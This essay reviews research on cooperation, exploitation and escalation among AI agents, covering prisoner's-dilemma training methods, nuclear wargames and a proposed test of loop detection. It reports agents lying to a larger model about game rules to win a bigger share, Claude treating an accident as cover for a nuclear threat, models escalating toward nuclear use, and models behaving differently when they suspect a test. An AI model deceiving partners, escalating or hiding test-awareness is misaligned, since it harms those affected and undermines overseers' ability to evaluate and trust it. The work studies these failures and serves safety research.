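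Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake causes no retaliation. But an opponent can defect every other round without triggering retaliation, averaging 4 points. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a rule that corrects mistakes and resists repeated exploitation without randomness. The paper assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but always know their payoffs exactly. A real agent often has to guess how much the other side loses in a conflict, so it can't calculate g this precisely.

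### Training that considers how the other side learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. If two programs learn the prisoner's dilemma this way and each treats the other's behavior as fixed, defecting always looks better, because it earns 2 extra points against a cooperator and 1 extra point against a defector. Both programs learn to defect and end up with 1 point each per round, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

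Language models can fall into this trap even though they have learned human norms about cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these norms would prevent it by training several open models against copies of themselves in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers renamed the actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognize the game. All of the models became greedy in all three games.

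Before changing its own behavior, an agent using LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) estimates how its actions will affect what the opponent learns. Defecting now may teach the opponent to defect later, so the agent takes that future loss into account. Small networks trained with LOLA in 2018 learned tit-for-tat. However, the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network), so Piche and colleagues consider it impractical for language models.

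They used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much more reward it leads to than the agent would normally expect in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A₁ + βγA₂H

A₂ is the other agent's advantage from the same action, and H is the sum of the first agent's past advantages, weighted toward recent rounds. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ reduces the weight of later rounds.

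Suppose an action takes 1 point from the agent and gives the other side 3, and βγ is 1. If the agent has been doing well and H is 2, the result is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training makes the action more likely. If H is −2, the result is −7, so training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help the other side after good rounds and to stop helping after bad ones.

### Results against greedy and learning partners

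One of the three games, Trust-and-Split, combines bargaining with conversation. In each round, two players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. They exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Their combined score is highest if both tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all. Both players see the hands and proposals after each round, so they can punish a lie in later rounds.

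Piche and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters eight times from different random starting points. For comparison, they trained greedy agents to maximize their own reward and cooperative agents to maximize the sum of both players' rewards. The table gives average points per round over 256 games for each of the eight versions.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
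| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative agents do best with each other but lose badly to greedy ones. When Advantage Alignment plays itself, it gets 83 percent of the cooperative agents' score, and it loses little to greedy agents. It also exploits partners that always cooperate, so it isn't reliably fair.

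A more demanding test was to train new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI set to use little reasoning, the new agent began to win after about 50 training steps. In some games it told the larger model that scissors beat rock and got it to accept a smaller share. New agents trained against Advantage Alignment found no such weakness and learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence than the table because the new agents were searching for ways to exploit their opponent.

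But the training was unreliable, as two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on a model from another family, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. The method also needs the other agent's rewards during training, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

Simply telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two bargaining games.

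### Learning from a mixture of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, changed the partners instead. They trained small networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemma games, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed rule. The rule set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from their partner's moves which kind they faced.

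Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other in experiments with ten random starting points. Agents that trained only against other learners, or that received a label identifying each partner, ended up defecting.

The proposed explanation is that playing with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt during a game, and other agents can pressure an agent that adapts. In a separate experiment, a new agent learned to make cooperation the adaptable agent's best reply while keeping most of the benefit for itself. When two agents that had learned to do this played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and neither could keep the larger share.

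Labels prevent email loops because a mail program has a fixed rule to stay silent when it finds one. They have a harmful effect on a learning agent because it can use them to choose a strategy in advance, which gives it less reason to respond to what its partner does.

The same skill can make an agent exploitative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model trained to influence its opponent's learning averaged 2.98 points per step in one game, while the opponent averaged 1.01. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), the agent also models its opponent, but it encourages cooperation using the cooperative and hostile strategies it learns.

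Remembering more of the past doesn't always help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many previous rounds language models could see in several games. Playing the prisoner's dilemma without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 percent when it saw 80. Several other models, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated almost every time with either history length. A long log helps an agent detect a loop, but it may also make some models more likely to retaliate.

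### Simulated international crises

Wargames give agents many more choices than cooperating or defecting. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, while another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

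Those models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer ones. It also notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in the original study.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. In each of 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

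The models never used any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most conciliatory action they chose was to return to the starting position, at 6.9 percent of their choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Payne's game included accidents, which work much like the mistake in tit-for-tat. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models used accidents to their advantage instead of correcting their opponent's false impression. Claude reasoned that one accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

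Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. The table uses Payne's scale, on which 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 would have looked restrained in a test without a deadline. But each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

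Recognizing the danger did not reliably lead to restraint. In one game, Claude described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then chose an expanded nuclear campaign because backing down might look weak. In another, it recognized the same kind of spiral and de-escalated. These examples resemble the migration agent that considered a lockout despite understanding the harm.

The game itself may have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so making a concession could mean losing. In at least one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The results are good evidence that these models can escalate when the situation rewards it, but we can't use them to separate the models' own tendencies from the effects of the game. League and Dawson (2026) ran another wargame with AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation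 Come From?* that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

### Whether instructions reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested simple remedies in a version of the 2024 wargame. They ran the game ten times with each remedy, using a small model that had received little safety training. Some remedies added a short instruction, and others lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words.

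| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation worked best. It asked the model to write private thoughts about how to reduce risk before choosing its actions. Nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country, or about six across all ten games, to none. The countries still escalated over time, but their average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the instruction.

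Elbaum and Panter's experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It tested one model, gave all eight countries the same instruction, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. An instruction that produces restraint when every country has it could leave a single country open to exploitation if its rivals don't have it.

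The evidence that training reduces escalation in wargames is weaker. In the 2024 study, the model that escalated most was the only one without training on human feedback. That training probably made the others escalate less, but the models differed in other ways too.

### A proposed test with live and replayed partners

The test described here is a proposal. It would measure whether an agent can recognize a loop and whether it can end one.

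Some existing tests fix the other side's moves in advance. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine rounds of a crisis follow a script and the model chooses only the tenth action. This makes models easy to compare because they all face the same history. But an agent can't end a conflict when the other side's moves are scripted, and the test can't show whether the agent notices that its actions have no effect on the other side. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of how models respond to nuclear-policy scenarios, but a sensible answer to a policy question is weak evidence of how a model would act in a long exchange.

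The proposed test would use a recorded partner as a control. Researchers would first let the agent interact with a live partner and record the partner's actions and their timing. They would then put a fresh copy of the agent in the same starting position and replay the recording, which would not respond to the agent's actions. The agent would face live and replayed partners in random order and report after each round whether it thought the partner was reacting to it.

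For example, suppose the agent plays profnath under the booksellers' rules, and bordeebook's price rises from $134.97 to $275 in three cycles. If the agent then skips an update, a live bordeebook stays at $275, but a recording made without the pause continues to $349. An agent that never changes its rule would receive identical prices from the live seller and the recording, and could only guess which it faced. The test therefore rewards agents that use pauses or probes well.

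The simulation should also include useful live exchanges, such as two programs correcting each other's errors. Otherwise an agent could score well by treating every responsive partner as a problem. Researchers would need to report five scores, because each one alone is easy to game.

| Score | How to measure it | Easy way to get a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Rounds before the agent identifies a harmful live loop | Raise the alarm immediately |
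| False alarms | Share of replays and useful exchanges that it calls harmful loops | Never raise the alarm |
| Cost of restraint | Work or profit lost in replays and useful exchanges because it holds back | Never hold back |
| Resolution | Share of harmful live loops that end with the owner's goal met or the decision returned to the owner | Send every conflict to the owner |
| Exploitability | Extra reward that a partner gains by training against a fixed copy of the agent | Retaliate against everything |

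A tournament that overrides an owner's instructions would count as a failure in the resolution score, even if all the agents accepted it. Researchers should separately report how often the agent asks for help, since an agent that refers every conflict to its owner would be of little use.

The partners should include programs that follow fixed rules, learning agents, language models from several companies, and agents trained to exploit forgiveness. Some should be kept from the agent and its developers until the final test. A few exchanges should include a person, since an agent may be dealing with someone prompting the other program.

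Measuring the false-alarm rate would require many replays. If an agent raises no false alarms in 100 replays, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If 1 exchange in 1,000 is a harmful loop, a 3 percent rate would mean about 30 false alarms for each real loop. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 replays with no false alarms.

Replays work best for prices, bids and file changes. In a conversation, the agent could easily identify a recorded partner because the recording wouldn't answer a direct question. Researchers could instead use a partner that answers questions normally but follows a fixed plan for its actions.

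### What may not transfer to real use

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames can expose failures but can't establish that a model is safe enough to influence real decisions. Likewise, failing this test would reveal a specific weakness, but passing it would be evidence only about partners and conditions like those tested.

The choice of partners is a weakness because the fixed rules in the experiment by Weis and colleagues consider only the previous round, so they can't represent a rival that waits 18 rounds before it strikes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that existing training methods often produce agents that fail with new partners. They blame this partly on free-riding, where one agent learns to rely on the other's work. Their method makes agents less vulnerable to changes in a partner's behavior,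 and they report reliable collaboration with unfamiliar partners, including in a task for language models.

Tests that use only copies of one model can also mislead. When two copies of GPT-5.2 met in Payne's game, the crisis lasted the full 40 turns, but the model lost all four of the no-deadline games it played against other models. Restraint hurt its results much more when its opponent wasn't also restrained.

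Copies can also fail in ways that a mixed group might avoid. The identical agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, all defected at the same time. Two tit-for-tat players that did this would never return to cooperation. If each independently forgave with probability one third, the chance that at least one cooperated in the next round would be 56 percent. Agents that always make the same choice can't break the deadlock this way, because neither cooperates first.

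Most of these simulations also leave out delays. A player in the prisoner's dilemma sees each move before choosing the next, but a real agent may receive an apology after it has already retaliated. Delays can make even a sound rule fail, as the 80 percent correction rule did with readings two rounds old. Researchers could repeat each trial with delays of different lengths and report the longest one at which the agent still ends the loop.

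Simulated agents rarely have an owner to consult. In the games, the payoffs are fixed and the agent has to act in every round. In real work, the best response may be to stop and ask which goal matters more, as the migration agents could have done. A realistic test would include owners who sometimes answer late, give incomplete instructions or disagree with each other.

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in the text a model writes while planning its actions, but a model may not write its suspicion down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If the planning text becomes less informative, researchers will find it harder to tell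 whether a model held back only because it suspected a test.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A model that suspects it is in a safety test might show more restraint than usual, while one that thinks it is playing a game might show less. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues did not mention the simulation and told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but a current model might not believe that claim.

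Researchers could check for this problem with small trials in real systems. For example, two maintenance agents could do ordinary work on a spare server, with strict limits on spending and permissions, while researchers compared their behavior with their test scores. Logs from past work would not be enough, because the other system recorded in a log can't respond to the agent.
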